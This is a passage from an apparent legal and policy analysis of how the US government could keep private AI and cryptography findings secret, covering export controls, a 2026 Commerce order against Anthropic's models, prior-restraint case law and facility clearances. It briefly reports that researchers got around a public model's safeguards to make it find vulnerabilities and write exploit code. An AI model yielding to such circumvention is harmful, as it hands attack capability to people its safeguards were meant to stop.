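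The review therefore seems to have faded in importance rather than come to a definite end. It suited a field in which a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, published fewer than 100 papers a year. As companies moved into cryptography, more of the important work was probably done by people who had never agreed to take part. The NSA had worried in 1982 that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and since authors sent their manuscripts to journals and the agency at the same time, it might have little time to react.

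### Why export control gives officials leverage

Export rules apply to technical information as well as to goods. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). US citizens and permanent residents aren't foreign persons, but an engineer on a work visa is, so a lab might need a license to show that engineer a colleague's notes.

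This makes export control a partial substitute for classification. The government doesn't have to own the information or have helped produce it, and nobody has to apply for a patent. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. Officials have used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But the rules restrict people by nationality rather than by clearance, so an American without a clearance can keep working on a controlled finding.

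The export rules generally don't cover technology that someone has published without restrictions, or technology that comes from fundamental research and is intended for publication. A university group that plans to publish a cipher attack is therefore fairly safe. But if a lab finds the same attack and agrees to the NSA's request to keep it secret, it no longer intends to publish, so the agreement may bring the finding within the rules.

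Commerce's control list includes technology for defeating encryption and for producing certain pathogens. It could therefore cover the unpublished cipher weakness (b) and perhaps the pathogen protocol (c). The list doesn't appear to include general methods of training AI models (d), but officials could try to add one by letter. A secret commercial method is a poor candidate for classification, but the exclusions don't exempt that kind of information from export controls.

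The government's earlier attempt to control encryption this way went badly. In the mid-1990s, most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the Munitions List, alongside weapons, and companies needed a license to sell them abroad. A well-equipped attacker of the time could try all of the about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys.

Officials also used the export rules to promote the Clipper Chip. Its standard was formally voluntary, and almost all written comments opposed it. But the government planned to allow exports of Clipper devices to nearly every country, according to ACM (1994), a society of computing professionals. AT&T had announced a secure telephone that used an older cipher, and then built Clipper into it. Few other companies followed. The government moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules in 1996 and dropped most of the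 limits in 2000. By then, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had challenged them in court. The controls had held back American sellers while foreign companies sold stronger products and programmers copied strong encryption software across borders.

### The order against Anthropic's models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

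The administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, an official said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the technique revealed only minor flaws, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same ones. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter.

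On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a license to send either model abroad or give any foreign person access, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick about this, Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

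Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal provisions that the letter relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a Commerce regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties," according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which is based on a copy of the letter. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the 2018 power.

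The order's legality is doubtful. Fable's customers get answers remotely without receiving the model's weights, and Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests members thought the existing law didn't cover it. The order also applied to foreigners everywhere, although the military intelligence regulation applies only to particular countries.

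The government could answer that a foreign lab can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough. The deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The order was easier to justify for Anthropic's own foreign researchers, because some of them handle the weights directly. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a rule might exclude the people needed to fix the problem.

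No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and public access to Fable returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious security problems, and computing power for joint research.

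In his withdrawal letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The firm had represented Legion, so it wasn't a neutral observer.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners after the government asked it to. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export bureau, whether the government could compel the next lab to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal," according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that such letters don't need sign-off from other departments, as export license applications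 do.

### Can a lab realistically refuse?

A cryptographer in 1981 could refuse the NSA fairly safely. The review's terms allowed refusal, and the agency had little to threaten an author with if they had no patent application or federal grant. AI companies have much more to lose, because they need government goodwill to sell to agencies, employ foreign researchers and release models abroad.

Anthropic has twice tested what the government can obtain by request or pressure. Earlier in 2026, it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the administration labeled the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. On August 27, federal judge Rita Lin struck down the designation and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's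 constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim."

A lab can refuse and win in court, but the ruling came six months after the designation. Negotiation over the export order restored the models in less than three weeks, and a company losing customers every day would find it hard to refuse to negotiate, even if it expected to win. The labs agreed to the cryptography pause that autumn, only months after seeing what had happened to a company that reportedly said no. This doesn't prove that officials threatened anyone, and the labs may have agreed because they too thought the work was dangerous.

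The pause is also more restrictive than the old review was. Authors in the 1980s finished their research, kept the right to publish it and could appeal to an outside panel. The labs reportedly stopped their research, and neither they nor the NSA has published any terms. In return, the labs have some say in what the public learns and when, and perhaps a better chance of avoiding a formal order.

Neither arrangement covers an outsider who finds the same result. In the 1980s an author who had never joined the scheme could publish freely. Today a university group or a foreign lab could do the same with an attack on a cipher, and a hostile government that found the attack could use it in secret.

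### Is voluntary restraint better than an order?

Requests are attractive mainly because they are fast. The NSA can call three companies in an afternoon, whereas a new regulation may take months and a statute longer. An agreement also spares the company the cost of a lawsuit and the government a ruling that might limit its powers. Officials can later widen or narrow an exception, such as the one reported for small cryptography teams, without rewriting a rule.

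The same informality makes the arrangement hard to challenge. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government has good reason to review powerful models before release, but objects to a process with no published criteria, fixed deadlines or appeal. De Mooy wants officials to publish the capabilities that trigger a review, give written reasons and allow a model's release if the deadline passes. Export rules for encryption once worked somewhat like this. The government told companies which key lengths needed a license but kept its assessment methods secret.

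A voluntary arrangement can have rules, as the 1980s scheme did with its appeal panel and its promise to give reasons where feasible. It can also become mandatory. Davida had warned about the kind of step the NSA was reportedly weighing in December 2026, within weeks of the pause, when it considered a clearance requirement.

Uneven coverage would be harder to fix. The NSA can negotiate with a few large labs, but a start-up outside those talks may not know which results the agency would want it to hold back. Telling the start-up which results those are would also give it a good idea of where to look for them.

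## Could Congress write a secrecy law for AI research, and would courts uphold it?

Congress could probably write a secrecy law that covers some private AI findings, but courts would be much more likely to uphold a narrow law than a general ban on publishing dangerous AI research. The main obstacle is the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the government to stop a publication in advance. The leading Supreme Court decision, from 1971, concerned the government's own secrets. The only ruling on secrets that an outsider had pieced together came from a trial judge in 1979, and no higher court reviewed it.

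### The Pentagon Papers test

In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers in a short unsigned opinion. It repeated that any prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and held that the government hadn't overcome it, but didn't explain what would have been enough.

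To determine when the government may block publication, lawyers look to the separate opinions of the six justices in the majority in the Pentagon Papers case, New York Times Co. v. United States (1971). Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed practically no restraint on the press. William Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people."

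Stewart's wording has become the usual test, and it is a demanding one. White was confident that publishing the most sensitive documents would do substantial damage, but he still voted to let the newspapers print them. Mark and Scher attribute the wording to the Court as a whole, although only two justices signed it.

White left more room for Congress. His conclusion applied "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization" for this kind of restraint. Thurgood Marshall objected that the government was asking judges for a power Congress had refused to grant. In 1917, for example, Congress had rejected a proposal to let the president ban publishing defense information during a war or the threat of one. A statute might therefore have changed some votes, but Stewart pointed out that the courts would have to decide whether it was constitutional.

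White also wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions under the espionage laws on facts that didn't justify an injunction. Congress may therefore have more freedom to punish the disclosure of an AI finding than to block it. But a law that made it a crime to publish one's own discovery would restrict speech because of its content. Courts normally uphold such laws only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test called strict scrutiny.

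### The hydrogen bomb article

The 1979 case was about an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which freelance writer Howard Morland had written for *The Progressive*. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the magazine's managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy on February 27 and asked it to verify the technical details. Officials decided that much of the article was Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's category of nuclear secrets, and offered to help rewrite those parts so that the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

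The magazine said that Morland had used only public information, which other countries already had or could get. The government replied that the article also contained a core of information that nobody had published. It also argued more broadly that even public facts could become secret when "drawn together, synthesized and collated" into something that would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The physicist Hans Bethe stated in an affidavit supporting the government that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the manuscript.

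Judge Robert Warren agreed with the government that the article contained important concepts that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant facts and make the right guesses. He compared this to the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which most of the magazine's readers could not have done.

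Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. Only five countries had one, 26 years after the first American test. He didn't think the article would let anyone build one in a basement, because that required a large industry and many capable scientists. He saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

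Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk." Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, and stressed that this time the government could rely on a specific statute. But he also concluded that he could have issued the injunction without one, which White and Marshall would probably have rejected.

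This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the 1971 opinions. Brennan objected that the government claimed only that publication "could" or "might" cause harm, and much of Warren's argument depends on what the article could do. If a terrible enough outcome makes up for a low probability, the government could justify restraining many kinds of AI research. Warren met the immediacy requirement by treating other countries' faster progress as the damage, even though any resulting bomb might be years away.

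Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists with suitable clearances. The two sides didn't agree to this, and on March 26 he barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts of the article while the case continued. The magazine appealed. The appeals court scheduled a hearing for September, and the Supreme Court declined to speed up the appeal.

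Then a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published Chuck Hansen's letter about hydrogen bombs, and the government gave up its case. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeal on October 1. Morland's article appeared in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

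The case shows that a judge may be willing to silence a private author who has never held a clearance, at least for several months. It doesn't establish that the Atomic Energy Act is constitutional when the government uses it this way. Because Morland was describing American weapons, the case also doesn't support secrecy for a private discovery that the government didn't already have.

Warren's argument about skill would also be harder to make now. He could treat Morland's synthesis as new because few people were able to produce it. If anyone with a chatbot can get the same synthesis in a minute, it is hard to call the information secret. The government could answer that the chatbot's replies are themselves disclosures and that it should stop them too, but it would then have to restrain every company with a capable enough model.

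### Are code and model weights speech?

The First Amendment might not protect everything a lab wants to release. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. He sued to challenge the encryption export rules of the 1990s. In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, finding that the rules amounted to a licensing system for publication.

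Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. The Ninth Circuit's September order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the May opinion after the court's judges voted to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules a few months later, and the court never issued a new decision on the question. Lawyers still cite the withdrawn opinion for its reasoning, but it isn't a precedent.

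Other appeals courts have since accepted that some code is speech, but have let the government regulate what the code does. The latest major decision, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), concerned files for 3D-printing guns. The judges rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects all code and set out a five-factor test for deciding when it does, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* explains. The court refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed (2026), the company that brought the case, then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something must also show some other sign of expressiveness to be protected.

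Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. An article in Lawfare argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights only instruct a machine. Mark and Scher agree, on the grounds that nobody discusses a model's trillions of parameters one by one. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read, criticize and improve.

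Researchers might answer that they publish weights so that others can study them, and that users have a right to receive the text a model produces. The Supreme Court has not settled this. But a secrecy law for findings would mostly affect papers, notes and conversations, which are clearly speech even if weights are not. A court might give commercial research somewhat less protection than academic work. Courts would probably uphold a restriction on releasing a dangerous model more readily than a ban on its developers explaining how they made it.

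### Why existing powers probably aren't enough

Mark and Scher analyze two policies: requiring approval before a company releases a model, and classifying AI research. They call the second a "classic prior restraint" because the government would forbid publication outright. Labeling research as classified would become a prior restraint only when the government enforced the label, for example by asking a court to stop a paper.

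They expect release approval to be easier to defend. Courts can accept a licensing system for speech if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and requires the government to justify a refusal. The government might also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills. The government didn't have to show that either group involved was about to attack the United States.

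In their view, both policies would need a new statute because of the major questions doctrine, which says an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, because the Clean Air Act didn't clearly authorize it. An agency that tried to classify AI research under an old, general law would face the same objection.

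President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in a 2023 order that required AI companies to report information. Mark and Scher point out, however, that Congress wrote the act mainly to secure supplies for national defense. A president can use it to make chipmakers fill the Pentagon's orders first, but it has no provision for keeping a mathematical result secret.

The doctrine may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a 2025 concurrence that the Court had not applied it to national security or foreign policy, where Congress often means to give presidents broad discretion. But the government would still need a statute that plausibly covered the research, and the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act each cover only a small part of it.

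The government would still have to prove harm under a new statute. Mark and Scher think a court would want hard evidence, and in September 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction. They found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. The encryption findings of 2026 have partly changed this, because a court could now examine a specific attack that government experts have checked, instead of a forecast about future models.

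### How the four findings would fare

**The nuclear design detail (a)** has the most legal support, since Congress has already passed a law covering it and Warren has enforced that law. A stricter judge might still doubt that the harm was immediate if the reader would need years and a supply of plutonium to use the information. The government's case would be weakest if other models gave the same answer.

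The harm from **the cipher weakness (b)** could be immediate and irreparable. If the attack works on ordinary computers, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could start using it within days, and nobody can make a stolen message secret again. But the government would have to explain its own public statement in December 2026 that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat." It could reply that there was no such threat because the labs had kept their methods secret. That would be a reasonable answer for a working attack, but not for a theoretical advance that would take years to turn into one.

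**The pathogen protocol (c)** might cause an epidemic, and few harms are as irreparable. But the government would have difficulty showing that an epidemic would "surely" follow from publication, because someone would have to obtain the materials, carry out the steps correctly and choose to release the result. Its evidence would be stronger if experts could show that the protocol removed the hardest step. A statute would also make the most difference for this finding, because no existing secrecy law clearly covers it, and White and Marshall were reluctant to act without Congress. The Federation of American Scientists warned Warren as early as 1979 that genetic engineering might someday produce means of destruction that nobody should publish.

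**The training method (d)** is the hardest to fit within the test. Publication is irreversible, but a rival would still need to reproduce the method, pay for the computing power, train a model and misuse it. The damage would therefore be neither certain nor immediate unless a court accepted Warren's view that helping a rival move faster is itself the damage. The lab probably wouldn't want to publish anyway. A dispute about which employees could use the method, or how large a model they could train with it, would mainly be about conduct and property, which Congress could regulate more easily than it could ban a paper.

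### What would the law have to decide?

Congress would first have to choose whether findings become secret when someone makes them or only when an official designates them. Automatic secrecy protects a finding before the government hears about it, as the Atomic Energy Act does for weapon designs. But an AI researcher often can't tell at first whether a result is dangerous. If discussing any such result could be a crime, the law would discourage harmless work and might be unconstitutionally vague. Designation is fairer because the researcher knows what the government has forbidden, but it works only if the government learns of the finding in time.

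Congress could combine the two by requiring labs to report a few specified kinds of results and keep them confidential for a short, fixed period while officials decide. A 30-day hold would match the contractor rule, but the hold could end automatically if the agency missed the deadline. Even this would be a prior restraint, and a reporting duty might discourage labs from investigating suspicious results.

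**Defining the field** would be at least as difficult. "Research that substantially increases AI capabilities" would cover much of computer science. A definition based on a specific harm, such as a practical attack on a listed cipher or a protocol that makes a listed pathogen easier to spread, would be easier to defend, and courts don't require a perfect fit. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing risk categories from the labs' own safety policies. A harm-based definition would still leave out discoveries nobody had anticipated, and a detailed list would show adversaries where to look.

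Who decides whether to classify a finding matters most for encryption, because the NSA might want to use an attack that other agencies want to defend against. Congress could give the decision to a senior official outside the NSA and require advice from civilian agencies that protect hospitals, banks and utilities. Requiring the official's personal signature, as the law now requires the energy secretary's before private nuclear work is classified, would discourage routine use of the power.

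Time limits should depend on how long secrecy remains useful. For a cipher weakness, Congress could allow a few months of secrecy and require the government to prove to a judge, before any renewal, that important systems still needed time to switch to another cipher. The need to keep a pathogen protocol secret has no natural end date, so the law would need a longer period or a different test for renewal.

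The lab would also need **judicial review** soon after any order, with the government carrying the burden of proof. The judge and defense lawyers would need access to the evidence and some way to assess it. Warren considered appointing independent experts but decided that they would only add to the conflicting opinions he already had. White had warned that if the disputed material stays secret, the decision gives little guidance to anyone else. A law could require judges to publish as much of their reasoning as they safely can, so that other labs would have some idea of the rules.

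A secrecy law could also raise a question of **compensation**. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. An order that only forbade a lab to publish its training method might not be a taking, since the lab was already keeping the method secret and could still profit from it. An order that stopped the lab from using the method in its products, or from letting most of its engineers work with it, would be much closer to a taking.

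Courts usually decide whether the government owes compensation for such restrictions by weighing the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. They are less inclined to order payment when the government is preventing a dangerous use. A lab would therefore have a better claim for a commercially valuable training method than for a pathogen protocol it could never safely sell. If the NSA secretly used a lab's cipher attack, Congress could require payment for that use, as it does for inventions under secrecy orders. A right to prompt payment would give agencies a reason to keep their orders narrow.

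Finally, the law would need a **duty to declassify**, requiring the government to lift the order once defenders have fixed the problem or someone else has published the finding. Under the nuclear rules, a leak doesn't automatically end secrecy. If an AI law followed them, American researchers might be unable to discuss an attack that a Chinese lab had already put online.

### Would such a law be worth having?

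The best argument for a statute is that the government already restricts AI companies without one. The cryptography pause has no published terms, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic offered no hearing. A statute could replace this behind-the-scenes pressure with known rules, a deadline and review by a judge. It would apply to a start-up that the NSA had never contacted as well as to the three or four largest labs. It could also cover the pathogen protocol, which mostly falls outside existing secrecy law.

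A short delay could save lives if it gave defenders time to act. Opponents of secrecy often point out that a rival will eventually make the same discovery, but Warren fairly answered that a delay can matter a great deal in itself.

The strongest objection to a statute is that officials would probably use it too often. They get the blame when a published finding causes harm, but rarely when a hazard kept secret goes unfixed. Most patent secrecy orders are renewed year after year. Stewart, who otherwise gave presidents wide latitude over secrecy, warned that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified," because people stop taking the system seriously.

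Secrecy can also make the public less safe, as Castro argues about encryption, and it would leave fewer people to find mistakes in a proposed fix. Secrecy might be especially hard to enforce for AI. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium helped the government keep nuclear secrets, but Mark and Scher note that people can share AI research, and even begin developing AI, on personal computers. For some findings, the government could control a later step instead, as Zhang and Henderson suggest for nuclear weapons. For example, screening synthetic DNA orders might prevent the use of a dangerous protocol without banning any scientific paper.

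The case for a law is fairly good for a working cipher attack or an unusually dangerous pathogen protocol, provided that officials must designate the finding and the secrecy order expires. The case is poor for general training methods, because a law covering them would be harder to defend in court and would interfere with far more ordinary research.

### Bills in Congress

There appears to be no publicly known bill from 2025 or 2026 that would classify privately funded AI research or findings. The closest proposals deal with transparency and theft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill that would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

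Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly proposed the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act. It would direct the NSA to identify weaknesses in advanced AI systems and issue guidance on protecting them from foreign theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. This guidance could help a lab protect its secrets, but it wouldn't make them government secrets.

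Either bill will expire if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will then have to introduce it again. The November 2026 elections did not end either bill.

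## How do classified contracts and facility clearances bring a lab's work under secrecy?

Congress has not given officials general power to classify private AI research, but a lab can give them some of that power by signing a contract. The executive order lets an agency classify what a company produces for it, so contract work meets the ownership-or-control test, which the lab's own research does not meet. The contract also imposes duties on the whole company, some of which affect research the government didn't fund.

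### How a company gets a facility clearance

A lab needs a facility clearance before any of its employees can see classified information under a contract. The clearance covers the company rather than a building. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, usually decides whether to grant one. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, estimates that DCSA oversees 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts.

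DCSA applies the industrial security rule, part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* contains the main requirements, which a company meets in roughly this order:

1. An agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company. The company can't apply for itself. It must need access to meet a legitimate government requirement, so a lab that merely wants to see what the NSA knows doesn't qualify.
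2. The agency issues a contract security specification, form DD 254. The form sets the clearance level, lists the kinds of secrets the company will handle and identifies the classification guidance that applies. A sponsor who applies after awarding the contract sends DCSA this form, the statement of work and the agency's written authorization, according to a Department of Defense briefing.
3. The company describes its foreign owners, lenders, customers and agreements on form SF 328.
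4. Key managers apply for personal clearances. The senior management official needs one, and DCSA decides which other directors, officers and owners do. The company formally excludes the rest from classified information.
5. The company appoints a facility security officer and an official to run its insider threat program, which looks for employees who might leak or steal secrets. Both must be US citizens and hold clearances.
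6. DCSA decides whether the company has a record of lawful conduct, whether any foreign influence is under control and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A facility clearance lets the company's cleared employees see classified information, but the lab needs separate approval to store it on site. An agency can also request a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract or agreement if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk. This might suit a lab that wants to do only one project for the NSA.

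### How long does it take?

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) doesn't publish an average time for granting a facility clearance, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's guide from a job board for people with clearances. After DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit its forms and 45 days to submit its managers' investigation requests and fingerprints. DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, often because the ownership charts or answers about foreign interests are inadequate. It issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025 and reported 247 cases pending.

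DCSA (2026) aims to finish vetting a company and its foreign ties within 14 days of receiving the package in 90 percent of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. These are targets in a June 2026 plan, not current performance.

The managers' own clearances may take much longer. According to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, the full process takes industry applicants 243 days for Top Secret and 197 days for Secret. At that pace, a lab that started in December 2026 with no cleared managers would wait until about August 2027 for a final Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their vulnerable encryption by then.

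A lab whose leaders already hold clearances could move faster. DCSA can also grant an interim clearance while the investigations continue, but Jones notes that DCSA's 2021 handbook requires the company to deal with any foreign ownership first.

### Foreign investors and the remedies

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt a classified contract. It doesn't matter whether the foreign interest has ever used that power. A company under FOCI can't get a clearance until it has satisfied DCSA that it has dealt with the problem. The industrial security rule, as eCFR reproduces it, provides several remedies:

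| Remedy | The foreign investor's position | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Owns shares but can't appoint a director | The board certifies that the investor won't have access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | Can appoint a director but doesn't effectively control the company | Adds at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director and sets up a security committee |
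| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | Adopts stricter versions of these safeguards and may face limits on the most sensitive information |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Effectively owns or controls the company | Puts the investor's votes in the hands of cleared US citizens whom the government has approved |

A special security agreement could be a problem for a lab that works on ciphers. Before a company under such an agreement can see certain sensitive categories of information, the government may have to find that access serves the national interest. According to ISOO, the agency that controls the information must also agree if it is Restricted Data, communications security information or the most closely held intelligence. The NSA controls communications security information.

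Even a company with few foreign owners may have a lot to disclose. At a March 2026 meeting between officials and contractors, an industry representative complained that answering the SF 328 question about any agreements with foreign persons takes months of internal coordination (ISOO, *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes*, 2026). An AI lab that sells to businesses around the world would probably find the question harder to answer than a company that makes submarine parts.

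Anthropic's ownership shows how the remedies might apply to a frontier lab. Its two largest corporate shareholders, Amazon and Google, are American. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that their shares would generally carry no votes, while Founder LLC would hold 50.1 percent of the voting power after the November 2026 public offering. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will then take over. DCSA would therefore probably care more about the founders' and trustees' citizenship and foreign ties than about Amazon's stake.

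The known foreign holdings look less powerful. Biddle (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* that Abu Dhabi is a part-owner of Anthropic. TSMC Partners, an affiliate of the Taiwanese chipmaker, was one of seven suppliers that agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia account for $20 billion of that.

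If neither foreign investor can appoint a director, a board resolution may be enough, although DCSA would examine Abu Dhabi's stake more closely because Abu Dhabi is a foreign government. If Abu Dhabi had a right to a board seat, Anthropic would probably need a security control agreement. Nothing in the public reports suggests the kind of foreign control that would require a proxy agreement. This assessment could change, because the non-voting shares become voting shares when their holders sell them. A cleared company has 30 days to report a significant change in its foreign ownership or influence.

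Negotiating a remedy lengthens the process, and Cooley GO, a law firm's site for start-ups, suggests that companies hoping for a clearance consider limiting foreign investment from the start. The largest labs have already raised their money, so it is too late for them to follow that advice.

### How much of the lab's research does the contract reach?

A contract mostly covers the work the agency pays for, and the classification guide determines how much of that work is secret. A guide for a codebreaking project might classify the target system as Secret and a working attack as Top Secret, but leave the general mathematics unclassified. The contract team would have to mark its discoveries according to the guide, even if nobody in the government had thought of them.

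The guide's scope can vary widely between contracts. If an agency pays a lab to run an existing chatbot on a classified network, the guide may cover the agency's documents and the questions its analysts ask, but not how the lab trained the model. If the agency pays for a new codebreaking model, the guide could cover the training data, the weights and the results. A lab therefore has good reason to negotiate the guide before it signs, though the agency can still revise its guidance while the work is under way.

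Some of the contract's effects extend beyond the team working on it. Derivative classification applies even to documents the company paid for itself. The DD 254 generally bars the company from publicly releasing any information about the contract, even unclassified information, without approval. The contractor's duty to submit findings that may need classification also applies across the company.

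The rest of the lab's research stays outside the contract's secrecy rules as long as the lab can show that it is separate from the classified work. Separate budgets help, because defense contracts usually give the government broad rights in technical data it paid for and much narrower rights in data a company developed entirely at its own expense. Separate staff, separate code and dated notes help show that nobody used the agency's secrets in that research.

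A lab could go further and put the classified work in a subsidiary. DCSA processes a parent and its subsidiary separately, so the duty to submit findings might then fall only on the subsidiary. However, DCSA can require the parent to hold a clearance too, and might well do so if the subsidiary's engineers relied on the parent's models and computers every day.

### When a secret insight would improve the commercial model

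Suppose engineers on a codebreaking contract find a training technique that helps the agency's model with long mathematical proofs. They can see that it would also improve the lab's commercial model.

The lab can use the technique if it is general, the guide doesn't cover it, and it reveals nothing about the agency's work. Someone would still have to review the notes before they left the classified system.

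The answer is different if the technique depends on something the agency told the team, such as which mathematical structures its secret attacks exploit. Notes and code that reveal this are classified, so the engineers can't share them with uncleared colleagues. If the lab trained its commercial model on these notes or code and users could extract the secret, the model might become classified too.

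Often the guide won't be clear, and waiting for the agency's answer could hold up a commercial release for weeks or months.

What the engineers remember is harder to control. An engineer who returns to a commercial team can steer colleagues toward a good idea without quoting a document. Even advising them against an approach could reveal that the agency had tried it and failed. The lab could keep cleared engineers away from related commercial work, but only a few people may be able to do either job well. Losing those people to either classified or commercial work might harm a small cryptography team more than the classification of any document.

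### Two teams, one result

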